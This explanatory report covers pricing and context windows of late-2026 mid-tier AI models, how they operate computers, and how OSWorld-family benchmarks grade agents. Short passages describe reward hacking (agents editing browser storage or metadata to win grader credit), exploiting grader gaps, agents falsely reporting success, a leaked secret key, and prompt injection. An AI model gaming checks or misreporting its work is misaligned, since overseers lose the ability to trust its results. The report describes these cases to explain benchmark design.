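# Long-context reasoning and computer use in mid-tier frontier models, and how agents' task execution is evaluated

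## What is a mid-tier frontier model, and how does it operate a computer?

A frontier model is an AI model close to the limit of what developers can build at the time. The best known, Anthropic's Claude, OpenAI's GPT and Google's Gemini, are large language models, which take in text and images and produce text. Since late 2024, some of them have also operated ordinary computer programs. Software sends the model a screenshot, the model responds with a mouse click or some typing, and the software carries that out and sends back a new screenshot. A model that chooses each action after seeing the result of the last is an agent.

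Each developer sells several models at different prices. A mid-tier model costs less than its developer's flagship and more than the developer's cheapest model. Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Terra are the main examples in late 2026. Both can operate computers and take in about a million tokens at once (a token is a fragment of text, often a short word or a piece of a long one).

### The tiers in late 2026

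Developers charge per token, and they charge more for the tokens a model writes (output) than for those it reads (input). Anthropic released Sonnet 5.5 on September 28, 2026 at $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens. The developer documentation, Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 5.5*, lists two models above it, Opus 5.5 at $4 and $20 and Fable 5.1 at $10 and $50. All three have a million-token window, and the two more expensive models are slower. The model below Sonnet was Haiku 4.5, which was nearly a year old and cost $1 and $5. Nine days after releasing Sonnet 5.5, Anthropic replaced Haiku 4.5 with Haiku 5.5. The programmer Simon Willison noted on his blog (Willison (2026), in *Introducing Claude Haiku 5.5*) that the new model costs $0.10 and $0.50 for prompts up to 100,000 tokens, and five times as much for longer ones. For prompts up to 100,000 tokens, Sonnet therefore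 went from twice the price of the cheapest Claude model to twenty times.

OpenAI has four model tiers, and its *Using GPT-6* recommends Astra for the most demanding work, Sol for complex work at a lower cost, Terra for visual reasoning and precise computer use, and Luna for large numbers of narrow tasks. Terra came out on October 26, 2026 with a context window of 1,050,000 tokens, according to TrustList's *GPT-6.1 Terra*, an entry in a software directory. OpenAI's enterprise rate card lists Terra at $1 and $5, and Luna at a tenth of that. By late November, OpenAI had released GPT-6.2 versions of the two higher tiers. Its *Flagship models* lists Sol at $2 and $10 and Astra at $8 and $40.

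Google's nearest equivalent is Gemini 4 Neon. *Introducing Gemini 4 Neon* (Kavukcuoglu, 2026) announced it on November 18 as offering frontier-level intelligence at a lower cost. TrustList's *Gemini 4 Neon* places it between Carbon, which is for the hardest long tasks, and Hydrogen, which is for quick everyday ones.

| Developer | Above | Middle | Below |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Fable 5.1, $10/$50; Opus 5.5, $4/$20 | Sonnet 5.5, $2/$10, 1M window | Haiku 5.5, $0.10/$0.50 |
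| OpenAI | GPT-6.2 Astra, $8/$40; GPT-6.2 Sol, $2/$10 | GPT-6.1 Terra, $1/$5, 1.05M window | GPT-6 Luna, $0.10/$0.50 |
| Google | Gemini 4 Carbon | Gemini 4 Neon, $3/$15, 1M window | Gemini 4 Hydrogen |

*US dollars per million input/output tokens, at standard rates for short prompts. The Fable and Opus prices are from the launch of Sonnet 5.5.*

The rows don't line up very well. GPT-6.2 Sol, a tier above Terra, costs the same as Sonnet 5.5, and Neon costs three times as much as Terra. Deccan Chronicle's *Google Introduces New Gemini 4 Neon AI Model* (2026) reports that Google compared Neon with GPT-6.2 Sol and with Anthropic's Opus 5.5, which is a tier above Sonnet. Google also has models outside the Carbon, Neon and Hydrogen scheme. In October, the developer-tools company Puter named an older and cheaper model, Gemini 3.6 Flash, as the one with Google's computer-use tooling (*Gemini API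 Pricing*, 2026).

The labels also change over time. In July, OpenAI's *Advancing the price-performance frontier with GPT‑5.6* (2026) called Terra the balanced model for everyday work, while the software company Box likened it to the "mini" models of earlier GPT-5 families. By December, OpenAI's *Compare models* had given the "everyday work" description to the $2 model. A tier is a position on one company's price list, so the middle models of two companies may differ considerably in ability.

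Mid-tier models still matter because a lot of actual use happens there. Anthropic made Sonnet 4.6 and then Sonnet 5 the default for its Free and Pro plans, so people on those plans used a mid-tier model unless they chose another. This is less true at OpenAI. In late October, ordinary chat in ChatGPT ran on Sol, and OpenAI offered its mid-tier model, Terra, only in Work and Codex, its products for longer tasks and for programming. Terra is meant for high-volume work. *Introducing GPT-6.1 Terra* gives the example of reading incoming invoices and entering their details into accounting software. A company might repeat that job thousands of times a week, and at that volume, half the price per token determines whether automation is worth the money.

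Anthropic ran Sonnet 5, the default model, through an automated audit for misaligned behavior, such as deception and cooperation with misuse. It did better than Sonnet 4.6 and somewhat worse than the more expensive Opus 4.8. It was also much weaker at hacking and never produced a working exploit in a test on the Firefox browser.

### Tokens and the context window

A million tokens is about 750,000 English words by Puter's rule of thumb of three quarters of a word per token. The newsletter handyai, in *Model Drop*, puts Sonnet 5's million at about 555,000. The difference probably comes from the tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens, which varies between models and even between versions of one model. Willison ran the same long prompt through two generations of Haiku and counted about 1.25 times as many tokens in the newer one. So two windows of a million tokens can hold different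 amounts of text, and the same document can cost different amounts on two models with the same price per token.

The context window is the largest amount of text and images, counted in tokens, that a model can process at once. It includes both the input and the model's output. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* lists a window of 1,050,000 tokens, of which at most 922,000 can be input, leaving 128,000 for output. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Sonnet 4.6* describes a million tokens as enough to hold an entire codebase or dozens of research papers in one request.

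Filling the window changes the prices. Once a request to Terra passes 272,000 input tokens, OpenAI doubles the input rate and multiplies the output rate by 1.5 for the whole request, which brings Terra to $2 and $7.50. Anthropic's documentation for Sonnet 5.5 lists a single rate of $2 and $10. A prompt of 900,000 tokens therefore costs about $1.80 on either model before it has written a word, and most of Terra's price advantage has gone. (OpenAI waives the surcharge in Codex for people who sign in with a ChatGPT account.)

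A long session can exceed even a million-token context window. The usual remedy is compaction, in which the system replaces the older parts of the session with a summary. This lets the agent keep working for longer, but it loses the details that the summary left out.

### One pass through the loop

Sonnet 5.5 takes text and images as input and outputs only text. To click, it outputs a short piece of text that names an action and a position, and the harness moves the pointer. The harness is the software around the model that supplies its tools, screenshots, instructions and limits.

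Suppose the task is to enter 4,180 in cell C7 of a spreadsheet that is already open. With made-up but typical numbers, the exchange runs like this:

1. The harness sends the instruction, a list of the actions the model may request (click, type, press a key, scroll) and a screenshot, say 1,280 pixels wide and 800 high.
2. The model locates column C and row 7 in the picture and replies with a left click at x = 312, y = 274, measured from the top left corner.
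3. The harness performs the click, waits a moment and sends a new screenshot. A border now surrounds C7.
4. The model requests the keystrokes 4180 and Enter. The harness types them and takes another screenshot.
5. The picture shows 4180 in C7 and the border one row down. The model requests no further action and writes a sentence to say that the figure is in place. The harness treats a reply without an action as the end of the attempt.

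Each round of observing and acting is a step. A spreadsheet row may be only 20 pixels high, so a click slightly too low puts the figure in C8, and the spreadsheet won't show an error. The model can catch the mistake only by reading the next screenshot carefully. Some harnesses let a model batch several actions in one step, such as clicking and typing, which uses fewer steps but means the model types before it has seen where the click landed. The model also decides when to stop, and it can stop too early or report success when the figure is in the wrong cell.

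Screenshots take up tokens, so computer use can require a long context. Suppose each screenshot takes 1,500 tokens, and the harness resends the whole history at every step so that the model can see what it has already done. After 100 steps the history holds 150,000 tokens, well inside the window, but the model has read 1,500 × (1 + 2 + … + 100) tokens, or about 7.6 million. On Terra that would cost $7.58 at the full input rate. Developers avoid most of this cost with caching, in which the system stores the part of the prompt it has already processed and reuses it at a much lower price. With Terra's cached rate of $0.05 per million tokens, the same 100 steps cost a little over 50 cents. A harness can also drop old screenshots, at the risk of losing something the model needed.

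These choices affect results as well as cost. When Anthropic launched Sonnet 5, it published a chart of scores on BrowseComp, a test of searching the web, then replaced it the same day because, it said, the chart used a simpler method that underestimated the model. For the corrected chart, the same model had a budget of ten million tokens with compaction and could call tools from within code. An older harness may also not work with a newer model. On Anthropic's own platform and on Google Cloud, Sonnet 5.5 does not accept the earlier version of the computer-use tool, so a developer cannot simply swap the new model into an old setup.

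The effort setting controls how much a model reasons before it acts. Terra has six levels, from "none" to "max", with "medium" as the default, while Sonnet 5.5 starts at "high". Each company names its own levels, so one company's "high" need not equal another's. OpenAI notes that more effort raises the number of tokens but not the price per token. Willison asked Haiku 5.5 to draw a pelican on a bicycle at each level. The drawing took 7 seconds and cost 0.09 cents at "low", and took over five minutes and cost 3.4 cents at "max", some 36 times as much. This trade-off recurs at every step an agent takes, so a score or price reported without its effort setting is hard to interpret.

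### Clicking, or calling an API

A programmer would enter the figure with a few lines of code that open the file, set C7 to 4180 and save it, rather than by clicking. If the spreadsheet is on a web service, one call to its API (the interface through which programs send it commands) does the same. The program doesn't have to click at the right coordinates, and it can read the cell back to check it. A model that can write code can do this too, usually with fewer tokens than clicking would take.

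Much software offers no such route, which is Anthropic's main argument for computer use. Anthropic says almost every organization has specialized or old systems that predate modern interfaces, and that automating them used to mean building a connector for each one. A model that works through the screen needs only what a human employee needs, but it is slower, less precise and easier to attack. Unlike code that writes to one cell without reading the web page, the model takes whatever appears on the screen into its context. Someone can therefore hide instructions in a page to try to hijack the agent, a technique known as prompt injection.

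### From the 2024 preview to Sonnet 5

Anthropic says that in October 2024 it became the first to offer a general-purpose model that could use a computer. It called the feature "still experimental—at times cumbersome and error-prone". Over the next sixteen months its Sonnet models improved steadily on OSWorld, a benchmark of several hundred tasks in real programs such as Chrome and LibreOffice.

Sonnet 4.6, released in February 2026, combined computer use with a million-token context window and compaction, both still in beta. It was priced at $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens. Anthropic wrote that early users saw human-level ability in tasks like filling out a multi-step web form, but that the model still lagged behind the most skilled people. In early tests of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, users preferred Sonnet 4.6 to Opus 4.5, the company's top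 model three months earlier, 59% of the time. The announcement also described a surprising strategy the model used in Vending-Bench Arena, a simulated business contest.

Sonnet 5 followed on June 30, 2026. Axios' *Anthropic debuts Sonnet 5 for everyday work* (2026) presented it as a cheaper way to bring agents to ordinary users, and Quartz (2026) called it a mid-tier model. Anthropic acknowledged that its Opus models had made the clearest recent gains in agentic work, and said that Sonnet 5 narrowed the gap. The introductory price of $2 and $10 was due to rise to $3 and $15 in September, but Anthropic made it permanent in August and kept it for Sonnet 5.5. To show computer use performance, the launch post plotted Sonnet 5's results on OSWorld-Verified, a version of the OSWorld benchmark, at several effort levels, so that buyers could see how much each improvement in the score would cost.

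## How does a computer-use benchmark score a task?

The scores Anthropic plotted for Sonnet 5 on OSWorld-Verified are percentages of tasks passed. After the agent stops, a program inspects the computer to decide whether it passed. For the spreadsheet task in the previous section, the program would open the saved file and read cell C7. An agent that filled in C8 instead would fail, whatever it reported. An agent that clicked on six wrong cells before finding C7 would pass, and so would one that wrote the figure with code.

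A grader decides how much credit an attempt earns. It can be a program like this one, a model or a person. Benchmarks differ in what information the grader is given and in how they turn its findings into a score, so the same attempt at an expense claim can earn 96% under one rule and zero under another.

### Setup, run, inspection

The original *OSWorld* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) has 369 tasks based on real uses of a computer. Each task consists of an instruction in plain English, a configuration file for the starting state and a script that evaluates the result. The tasks run on a virtual machine, a complete computer simulated in software, so every attempt can begin from the same state.

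One task tells the agent to copy a screenshot from the desktop to wherever the cursor is in a document. It goes like this:

1. The configuration file makes the machine open the document in LibreOffice Writer and press the down arrow eight times, which leaves the cursor on the ninth line.
2. The harness gives the agent the instruction and a first picture of the screen. The agent then observes and acts until it stops or runs out of steps.
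3. The benchmark's software does any post-processing the task needs and retrieves the files or settings that the grader has to examine.
4. An evaluation function compares what it has retrieved with the expected result and returns a score.

Checking a browser setting takes different code from checking an edited image, so Xie and colleagues wrote 134 evaluation functions for the set.

The research group Epoch AI points out that OSWorld does not grade anything between the start and the end. A model loses nothing by reaching the target state through an odd or unintended series of actions. This is a sensible default, since most things one does on a computer can be done in several ways, and a grader that insisted on one of them would fail many correct attempts. About 8% of the tasks have no solution at all, usually because the instruction calls for something the application doesn't support. There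 the agent should say that the task is infeasible, and its statement is what earns the credit. (An agent that gave this answer to everything would score about 8%.)

Eight tasks use Google Drive, and they can break during setup, for instance when a changed network address interferes with the login. Testers may leave them out, so published scores cover either 369 tasks or 361. An agent that passes 300 of the other 361 tasks scores 83.1% if the eight are left out, and 81.3% if they break and stay in the count.

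Xie and colleagues also tested people, who completed 72.36% of the tasks, while the best model completed 12.24%. The human result is the "human level" with which people compare OSWorld scores, but it is unreliable because it dates from 2024, before anyone had repaired the faulty tasks. Some of the human failures may have been grading errors. The benchmark's maintainers still used this figure in July 2025, when they presented model results on the repaired tasks.

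### What the 2025 rebuild repaired

XLANG Lab at the University of Hong Kong, which maintains OSWorld, spent more than 400 hours on four rounds of checks before the benchmark's first release. Over the next 15 months, it received about 300 reports of problems, many from companies testing their own agents, including OpenAI, Anthropic and ByteDance. A team of about ten spent roughly two months on repairs. XLANG Lab's *Introducing OSWorld-Verified* (2025) describes what they found and concludes that reliable grading "consumes more human resources than we imagined".

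Many of the faults came from relying on live websites. Speedtest.net removed the export button that one task depended on. Budget.com began to show CAPTCHAs, puzzles meant to keep out automated visitors. Booking tasks became outdated as their dates passed. XLANG Lab rewrote the code that read these pages, replaced some sites with equivalents and lengthened the booking windows.

Other tasks broke because of timing. In the screenshot task, the eight arrow presses work only if Writer has finished loading. On a slow machine they could come too early and leave the cursor on the wrong line, so an agent that followed its instructions exactly would put the picture in the wrong place. Setup now waits for the program to open. XLANG Lab called it absurd that the agent's score had correlated with the speed of the tester's machine.

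The most instructive faults were in the graders. One task is to double-space the first two paragraphs of a document, which have an empty line between them. Selecting both paragraphs together also changes the spacing of the empty line, while selecting them one at a time doesn't. Any user would accept either result, but the grader accepted only one. Another task was to change the background of VS Code, a code editor. The designers had marked this as impossible because the built-in options don't allow it, but models found an extension that does. These solutions received no credit because the original rule counted only giving up as correct.

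XLANG Lab mostly changed the graders rather than the instructions, to keep new scores close to old ones. It added alternative correct answers, allowed a range of shades where a task asked for a color, and made spreadsheet checks ignore a stray dollar sign. One function for comparing documents now returns a number between 0 and 1 instead of pass or fail. Most of these changes make the grader more forgiving, so the same agent would probably score somewhat higher after the rebuild. Epoch AI notes that the team keeps revising the instructions, and therefore considers the value of comparisons over time uncertain.

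The rebuild also moved the benchmark to Amazon's cloud, where up to 50 virtual machines can run at once and a full evaluation takes minutes instead of more than ten hours. Developers can still run the tasks privately, but for an entry on the verified leaderboard, XLANG Lab either runs the agent itself or accepts monitoring data and trajectories (full records of what the agent saw and did during each attempt) from an institution it trusts. This arrangement addresses a complaint in the same post that some groups had quietly modified tasks to get higher scores.

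### Longer tasks and partial credit

By mid-2026, the best agents passed more than 80% of OSWorld-Verified, which left little room to tell them apart. Its tasks were also short, taking a person a median of about two minutes, and seldom involved more than two applications. *OSWorld 2.0* (Yuan, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) replaced them with 108 workflows that take a skilled person a median of about 1.6 hours. These times are estimates. Two annotators each gave a range for a task, such as two to five hours, and the published figure combines the midpoints.

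XLANG Lab learned in 2025 how much trouble live websites cause, so the new benchmark has 31 of its own, including MailHub (modeled on Gmail), TeamChat (Slack) and VaultBank (an online bank). The invented names keep an agent from going to the real Gmail after it closes a tab. Each site stores its contents in a structured file. Setup loads a prepared version of that file with the right emails, transactions and old records, and the grader reads the changed version at the end. The agent can still search the open web.

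In ten of the tasks, the situation changes while the agent is working. In one, an accountant's assistant fills in purchase orders under rules that a manager has posted in TeamChat. Partway through, new messages make an exception for one item, raise the hardware budget and change the approved vendor. An agent that read the channel only at the start will complete the orders under the old rules.

Six tasks test whether the agent asks for help when it should. In an application for a DS-2019, a document that exchange visitors need for a US visa, the certificate on file shows $12,000 but the program costs $18,000. Nothing on the computer can resolve the discrepancy, so the agent has to ask a simulated user, a model (Claude Sonnet 4.6) with a limited set of facts about the task. The simulated user answers only from those facts, so the agent cannot get it to do the work.

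Each task has a list of weighted checkpoints, 27.25 on average, because a pass/fail grader would be too crude for work of this length. The grader tests all of them against the final state of the computer, in no particular order. A task's partial score is the weight of the checkpoints the agent passed divided by the total weight, and the benchmark's partial score is the average over all tasks. Binary completion is the share of tasks with a partial score of exactly 1.00. Yuan and colleagues treat binary completion as their main result, and Epoch AI charts it too, but Steel.dev's *OSWorld 2.0*, an online leaderboard, ranks by partial score. The best run in the June paper, by Claude Opus 4.8, scored 20.6% by binary completion and 54.8% by partial score, so a single OSWorld 2.0 figure is hard to interpret without knowing which measure it uses.

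### Who checks the grader?

Yuan and colleagues call most checkpoints functional, meaning that code checks a file, a database entry or the state of a website. Whether an edited photo meets a visual requirement or an email suits its occasion is hard to check with code, so a model answers yes-or-no questions from a checklist instead. Model-based judging accounts for 11.53% of the total credit and at most half of the credit for any one task. The judge is again Sonnet 4.6, which agreed with human graders on 98.5% of decisions in a validation set but is also one of the agents the paper evaluates.

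Each task went through three rounds of testing before it entered the benchmark. First, a coding agent wrote automatic tests of the scoring rules. Two people then did the whole task to check whether the instruction and materials were sufficient and whether the checkpoints covered the important work. Finally, several leading agents attempted the task, and the team read their trajectories for solutions nobody had thought of. The team removed tasks that remained ambiguous or unsolvable.

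Part of this work was looking for reward hacking, in which an agent earns credit from the grader without doing what the task required, for example by editing browser storage or a project's metadata. An agent can also get unearned credit without tampering, because of gaps in what the grader checks. In one of the paper's examples, the task is to find the shortest walking route, but the grader checks only the places along the way, so a driving route through the same places would pass. The team looked for such gaps by hand, in the agents' trajectories and with adversarial tests in which a coding agent tried to get credit without doing the task.

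The first OSWorld often made the opposite error, rejecting correct answers. If a task had a limited set of acceptable answers, the team loosened the check or passed it to the model judge; otherwise, it tightened the instruction or dropped the task. Loosening a check also makes it easier for wrong answers to pass, so fixing one kind of error can increase the other.

The audits did not catch everything. In one recorded attempt at the DS-2019 task, Claude Opus 4.7 noticed the missing $6,000, asked the user about it, checked the new certificate and submitted the application. It still lost some credit. Yuan and colleagues attribute this to a canonicalization issue in the grader, meaning that the grader did not convert equivalent entries to one standard form.

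Further corrections are therefore inevitable. The paper's rule is that each correction creates a new release instead of changing a published one. Each release has fixed labels for its tasks, websites, code and virtual machines, and scores are comparable only within a single release. The paper's results belong to release v2026.06.24. Later scores come from elsewhere. Steel.dev lists one score for GPT-5.6 Sol from OpenAI's launch announcement and another on an "offline subset" dated August 8, which ran with simulated delays at roughly 75 minutes per task. Under the same rule, scores labeled OSWorld 2.1 should be compared with other 2.1 scores, not with those from June.

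### An expense claim, stage by stage

Yuan and colleagues trace one attempt. The user attended NeurIPS, a machine learning conference, also gave a talk at Stanford, and wants the costs reimbursed. In the instruction, the user mentions registration, flights and hotel, and says that the receipts should be in the inbox. The agent has to find nearly everything else. A policy document is open at the start, with tabs for the inbox, the bank and ExpenseFlow, the claims system.

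The agent starts by reading the policy, and by step 9 it has found the account codes, which it could not have guessed: 10120 for conference airfare and 10148 for the subsistence allowance. It then opens the receipts in the inbox. The receipt for four nights in Menlo Park lists $1,846.00 for the nights, $260.61 in service fees and $247.38 in taxes, and only the total of $2,353.99 matches the bank charge. At step 139 the agent opens one of the user's old expense reports, because the employee number and cost center appear nowhere else. At step 249 it filters the bank records for travel and finds the two flights and two stays it expected from the receipts. It then writes a short program that pastes screenshots of the evidence into three Word documents. It doesn't start the claim form until step 290, and submits it at step 492 with five expense lines, an approver and the three attachments.

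This attempt earned a partial score of 0.76. It lost points because the location for the daily allowance was slightly off and a few images were missing from the attachments. Under binary scoring, which credits only full completion, it gets zero, the same as an agent that never opened the policy.

The gap can be narrower still. Suppose the grader had 27 checkpoints of equal weight (these are invented), and a better attempt got all but one of them right:

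| Invented checkpoints | Number | Passed |
|---|---|---|
| Name, employee number, cost center, currency and form template | 5 | 5 |
| Amount, date and account code on each of five expense lines | 15 | 15 |
| Three attached documents | 3 | 3 |
| Policy notes acknowledged, approver chosen, claim submitted | 3 | 3 |
| Location for the daily allowance | 1 | 0 |
| Total | 27 | 26 |

The partial score is 26/27, or 96.3%. If the designers had thought the location important and given it a tenth of the total weight, the partial score would be 90%. The binary completion score is zero in both cases.

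The two measures can rank agents in opposite orders across a benchmark. An agent that got 26 of 27 checkpoints on every task would have a partial score of 96.3% and a binary completion rate of zero. An agent that completed half the tasks and did nothing on the rest would score 50% on both. The real results show a smaller reversal. With batched actions, GPT-5.5 is slightly ahead of Claude Opus 4.7 on partial score, 49.5% to 48.9%, but clearly behind on binary completion, 13.0% to 18.2%.

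Which score is more useful depends on what happens to the work afterwards. If the claim goes straight to the finance department, a wrong location may lead to a wrong payment or a rejected claim, even though 96% of the items are correct. If the user reviews the claim first, fixing one field takes a minute, and the agent has saved most of an afternoon. Even then, the partial score somewhat overstates the agent's usefulness, because the user doesn't know which of the 27 items is wrong and may have to check them all. Neither score measures the time it takes to find and fix the errors.

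### Grading the route instead of the result

All scoring so far is based on the state of the computer after the agent has finished. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue in *OSWorld-Pro* for examining the steps as well. Their benchmark, which Nvidia released in September 2026, has 305 tasks divided into 2,814 subgoals, about nine per task. The subgoals form a sequence in which later ones depend on earlier ones.

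Wang and colleagues have three complaints about grading only the outcome. First, an agent that fails at the first subgoal and one that fails at the ninth both get zero if neither has produced the final file. Second, a strong agent may reach the right outcome illegitimately, such as by finding the answer key. Third, the final state doesn't show which steps helped and which were wasted. The first complaint applies to the original OSWorld, which they use for comparison. The checkpoints in OSWorld 2.0 already distinguish an agent that got halfway from one that got nowhere, provided the work left a trace. The other two complaints apply to both versions.

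In a simple example from their guidelines for annotators, the goal is to open a presentation, add a slide at the end, title it "Closing remarks" and save the file under a new name, which makes four subgoals. For every step in a trajectory, the annotator records which subgoal the agent was working toward, whether that subgoal was feasible, whether the step made visible progress and whether it completed the subgoal. A click on the New Slide button targets the second subgoal and completes it if the slide appears. Looking again at a slide that is obviously there does not count as progress.

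Trajectories average 55 steps, so annotating a single task took between 5 and 20 hours. The project produced 67,264 labels in more than 5,000 hours. A reviewer labeled each trajectory before seeing the annotator's labels, and sent the trajectory back if the two sets of labels differed on more than 5% of the steps.

These people labeled trajectories recorded beforehand and did not grade the models in the results table. Wang and colleagues used the labels to design and test a judge, GPT-5.6 Sol at its highest effort setting, which then graded the models. The judge receives the whole trajectory in one request, including up to hundreds of screenshots and the agent's actions and stated reasoning. Its verdicts on whether a subgoal was completed matched the human labels about as often as a second person's did (94.1% against 95.6%), but it was much worse at recognizing infeasible subgoals. In grading,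 the judge decides which subgoals an agent completed, and people determine only which were feasible. OSWorld-Pro therefore uses far more human annotation than OSWorld 2.0 and far less grading code.

The headline score is the share of tasks in which the agent completed every feasible subgoal, so an agent that completes eight of nine gets no credit for that task. GPT-5.6 Luna completed 93.2% of feasible subgoals, which is a partial score, and 74.4% of tasks, which is binary completion.

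| | OSWorld-Verified | OSWorld 2.0 | OSWorld-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 369 or 361 | 108 | 305 |
| What the grader examines | Final state | Final state | Every step |
| Units of credit | Usually pass or fail | About 27 weighted checkpoints | About 9 ordered subgoals |
| Who decides | Code | Code, with a model for 11.53% of the credit | A model, tested against human labels |
| Headline score | Tasks passed | Tasks with every checkpoint passed | Tasks with every feasible subgoal completed |
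| Usual step limit | 100 | 500 | 250 |

A grader that checks only the final state misses wasted effort. Wang and colleagues found that Claude Opus 5 sometimes completed all the subgoals of a task but still spent long stretches on actions unrelated to any of them, in one case 59 steps. The user pays for those steps and waits through them, but the final file looks the same. Such a grader can also miss damage. Yuan and colleagues describe an agent that successfully published a code repository with a secret key still in one of its files. They added eight checks for side effects such as leaked passwords, a full disk and weakened security settings, but they report the results separately and do not subtract them from the score.

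The step-by-step judge can also miss errors. It counts a subgoal as complete if any one step completed it, so an agent could build a chart, accidentally delete it ten steps later and still get credit. A program that opened the finished file would detect the missing chart. The judge also works from screenshots and cannot open the file, so a total that an agent typed in by hand may look just like one that a formula calculated. And because the judge reads the agent's reasoning too, a confident but mistaken account of a step might affect its verdict, but would not affect the result of a script that reads cell C7.

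The fixed order of subgoals causes another difficulty. The judge's instructions let it match each step only to the current subgoal or a later one. This suits an agent that works through the applications as a person would, but it works less well for an agent that drafts the report first and goes back to fix the spreadsheet, or one that builds all three documents with a single program, as the agent with the expense claim did. OSWorld 2.0's grader checks whether those documents exist, regardless of the order in which the agent made them.

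## How well do mid-tier models operate a computer?

How well mid-tier models operate a computer depends on the test. In 2026, Claude Sonnet 5 passed 81.2% of the short tasks in OSWorld-Verified, Claude Sonnet 4.6 fully completed 8.3% of the long ones in OSWorld 2.0, and GPT-6.1 Terra earned 98% of the available credit in a test of office work. Some of that spread reflects progress between models, but much of it comes from task length and how graders award credit.

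### The Sonnet models on OSWorld

The upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, announced in Anthropic's *Introducing computer use, a new Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and Claude 3.5 Haiku* (October 2024), passed under 15% of OSWorld's tasks. Sixteen months later, Sonnet 4.6 passed 72.5%. Anthropic gave both figures when it announced its purchase of the company Vercept in February 2026, according to CalcSnippets' short web article *Claude's Computer Use Jump to 72.5 Percent on OSWorld*.

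The two figures come from different versions of the benchmark. Anthropic used the original OSWorld for models before Sonnet 4.5, and OSWorld-Verified, a repaired version with more forgiving graders, for Sonnet 4.5 and later models. XLANG Lab's verified results allow a cleaner comparison because they cover every Sonnet model from 3.7 to 4.6 on the repaired version. Yutori, which makes its own computer-use agent, reproduces these results in its *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* (2026).

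| Model | 15 steps | 50 steps | 100 steps | Date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 3.7 | 27.1% | 35.8% | 35.6% | July 2025 |
| Sonnet 4 | 31.2% | 43.9% | 41.4% | July 2025 |
| Sonnet 4.5 | 42.9% | 58.1% | 62.9% | October 2025 |
| Sonnet 4.6 | | | 72.1% | March 2026 |

*Share of OSWorld-Verified tasks passed, by step limit. Each figure comes from a single run.*

The pass rate doubled between Sonnet 3.7 and Sonnet 4.6. Raising the step limit from 50 to 100 did not improve the two older models' scores, whereas Sonnet 4.5 gained nearly five points. A difference of a point or two means little in a single run, but the pattern makes sense because extra steps only help an agent that is still making progress after the first 50.

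Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the technical report that accompanied Sonnet 5, reports that the model passed 81.2% of 361 tasks, averaged over five runs at maximum effort with up to 100 steps. That is 2.7 points, or about ten tasks, more than Sonnet 4.6 scored when Anthropic retested it. Sonnet 4.6 had originally scored 72.5%, but it scored 78.5% after Anthropic fixed a bug in the tool that lets the model zoom in on the screen and raised the limit on tokens per turn from 16,000 to 128,000. Anthropic concluded that it had been underreporting the older model's performance. The change in measurement therefore accounts for six of the 8.7 points between Sonnet 4.6's original score and Sonnet 5's.

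Changing the harness can affect the score as much as changing the model. In May, the company Pointer ran Sonnet 4.6 in a harness that also let it act through code, and the model passed 81.5% of the tasks. XLANG Lab lists its score without code actions as 72.1%.

By Sonnet 5's launch, scores on OSWorld-Verified were close together. GPT-5.5 scored 78.7%, Gemini 3.5 Flash 78.4%, and Opus 4.8, the more expensive Claude model, 83.5%. The benchmark was approaching saturation, the point at which leading models score so high that it no longer separates them. Epoch AI takes saturation on OSWorld to mean that a model can carry out simple, realistic tasks on a Linux machine. This doesn't establish whether the model can complete an afternoon's work across several applications.

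### OSWorld 2.0 in June and afterwards

On the longer tasks of OSWorld 2.0, the June 2026 results were far lower. With one action per step, a limit of 500 steps and maximum effort, Sonnet 4.6 completed 8.3% of the tasks (9 of 108) and Opus 4.8 completed 18.5% (20 of 108). Their scores were much closer when partial credit was counted, at 41.5% and 49.3%. The *OSWorld 2.0* paper describes Sonnet's failures as typically errors of exactness rather than complete breakdowns, which would explain the smaller gap in partial credit.

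The gap between tiers also depends on how many steps the agents may take. Yutori's *OSWorld 2.0 Leaderboard* (2026) lists partial scores of 20.0% for Sonnet 4.6 and 20.3% for Opus 4.7 with a limit of 150 steps, 35.8% and 39.8% with 300, and 41.5% and 49.1% with 500. Snorkel AI's *Computer Use* reports a binary score of 4.6% for both models at 150 steps. Presumably most attempts ran out of steps before Opus 4.7's greater ability could affect the score, so a low step limit can make two models look equal, as can a test that is too easy.

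Later results are higher, but developers and leaderboards quote them as partial scores. On Yutori's list of September 3, with 500 steps, GPT-5.6 Terra (OpenAI's mid-tier model at the time) scored 50.2%, GPT-5.6 Sol 62.7%, Claude Opus 5 70.6%, GPT-6 Astra 72.6% and Claude Fable 5.1 77.9%. The best partial score in June was 54.8%, so the top score rose 23 points in under three months. These scores aren't comparable with June's best completion rate of 20.6%, and they don't show how many more tasks the agents completed.

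OpenAI published Astra's 72.6% along with its speed, about 40 minutes per task in simulations that included delays. It reported 65.7% in about 75 minutes for GPT-5.6 Sol. That is three points above Sol's figure on Yutori's list, so even partial scores for the same model can come from different setups. In the academic paper *CUA-SPEEDRUN*, Aggarwal, Jang and colleagues (2026) ran Astra on 52 OSWorld 2.0 tasks chosen to represent the rest. Astra earned partial scores of 75.0% and 76.9% at two effort settings, which gives some independent support for the general level OpenAI reported.

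Developers emphasized other tests for the current mid-tier models. The summary at the top of Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Sonnet 5.5* (2026) reports that the model scored 70.6% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a programming test, and two points below Opus 5.5 on GDPval-AA, a test of work from various occupations. It also reports that Sonnet 5.5 is the first Sonnet model to beat the video game *Pokémon Red* working only from screenshots. This is some evidence of persistence because the game is long, but the game is also turn-based and waits for the player's next move. OpenAI introduced GPT-6.1 Terra with results on Agents' Last Exam, a benchmark of professional tasks.

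### Office work in a browser

The most detailed evidence on Terra's computer use is *Browser-based office work for AI agents is solved*, published on December 8, 2026 by Artificial Analysis, a company that tests and compares AI models. The company wrote 52 tasks in Excel, Word and PowerPoint for the web. In each task, the model gets a short brief and the files to edit, which are stored in a real OneDrive folder.

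In the article's example, an agent must enter the June total in cell C5 of a small spreadsheet. The agent enters 200, saves the file and calls a tool named "finish". A program then opens the saved file and checks that C5 shows 200 and that the other cells haven't changed.

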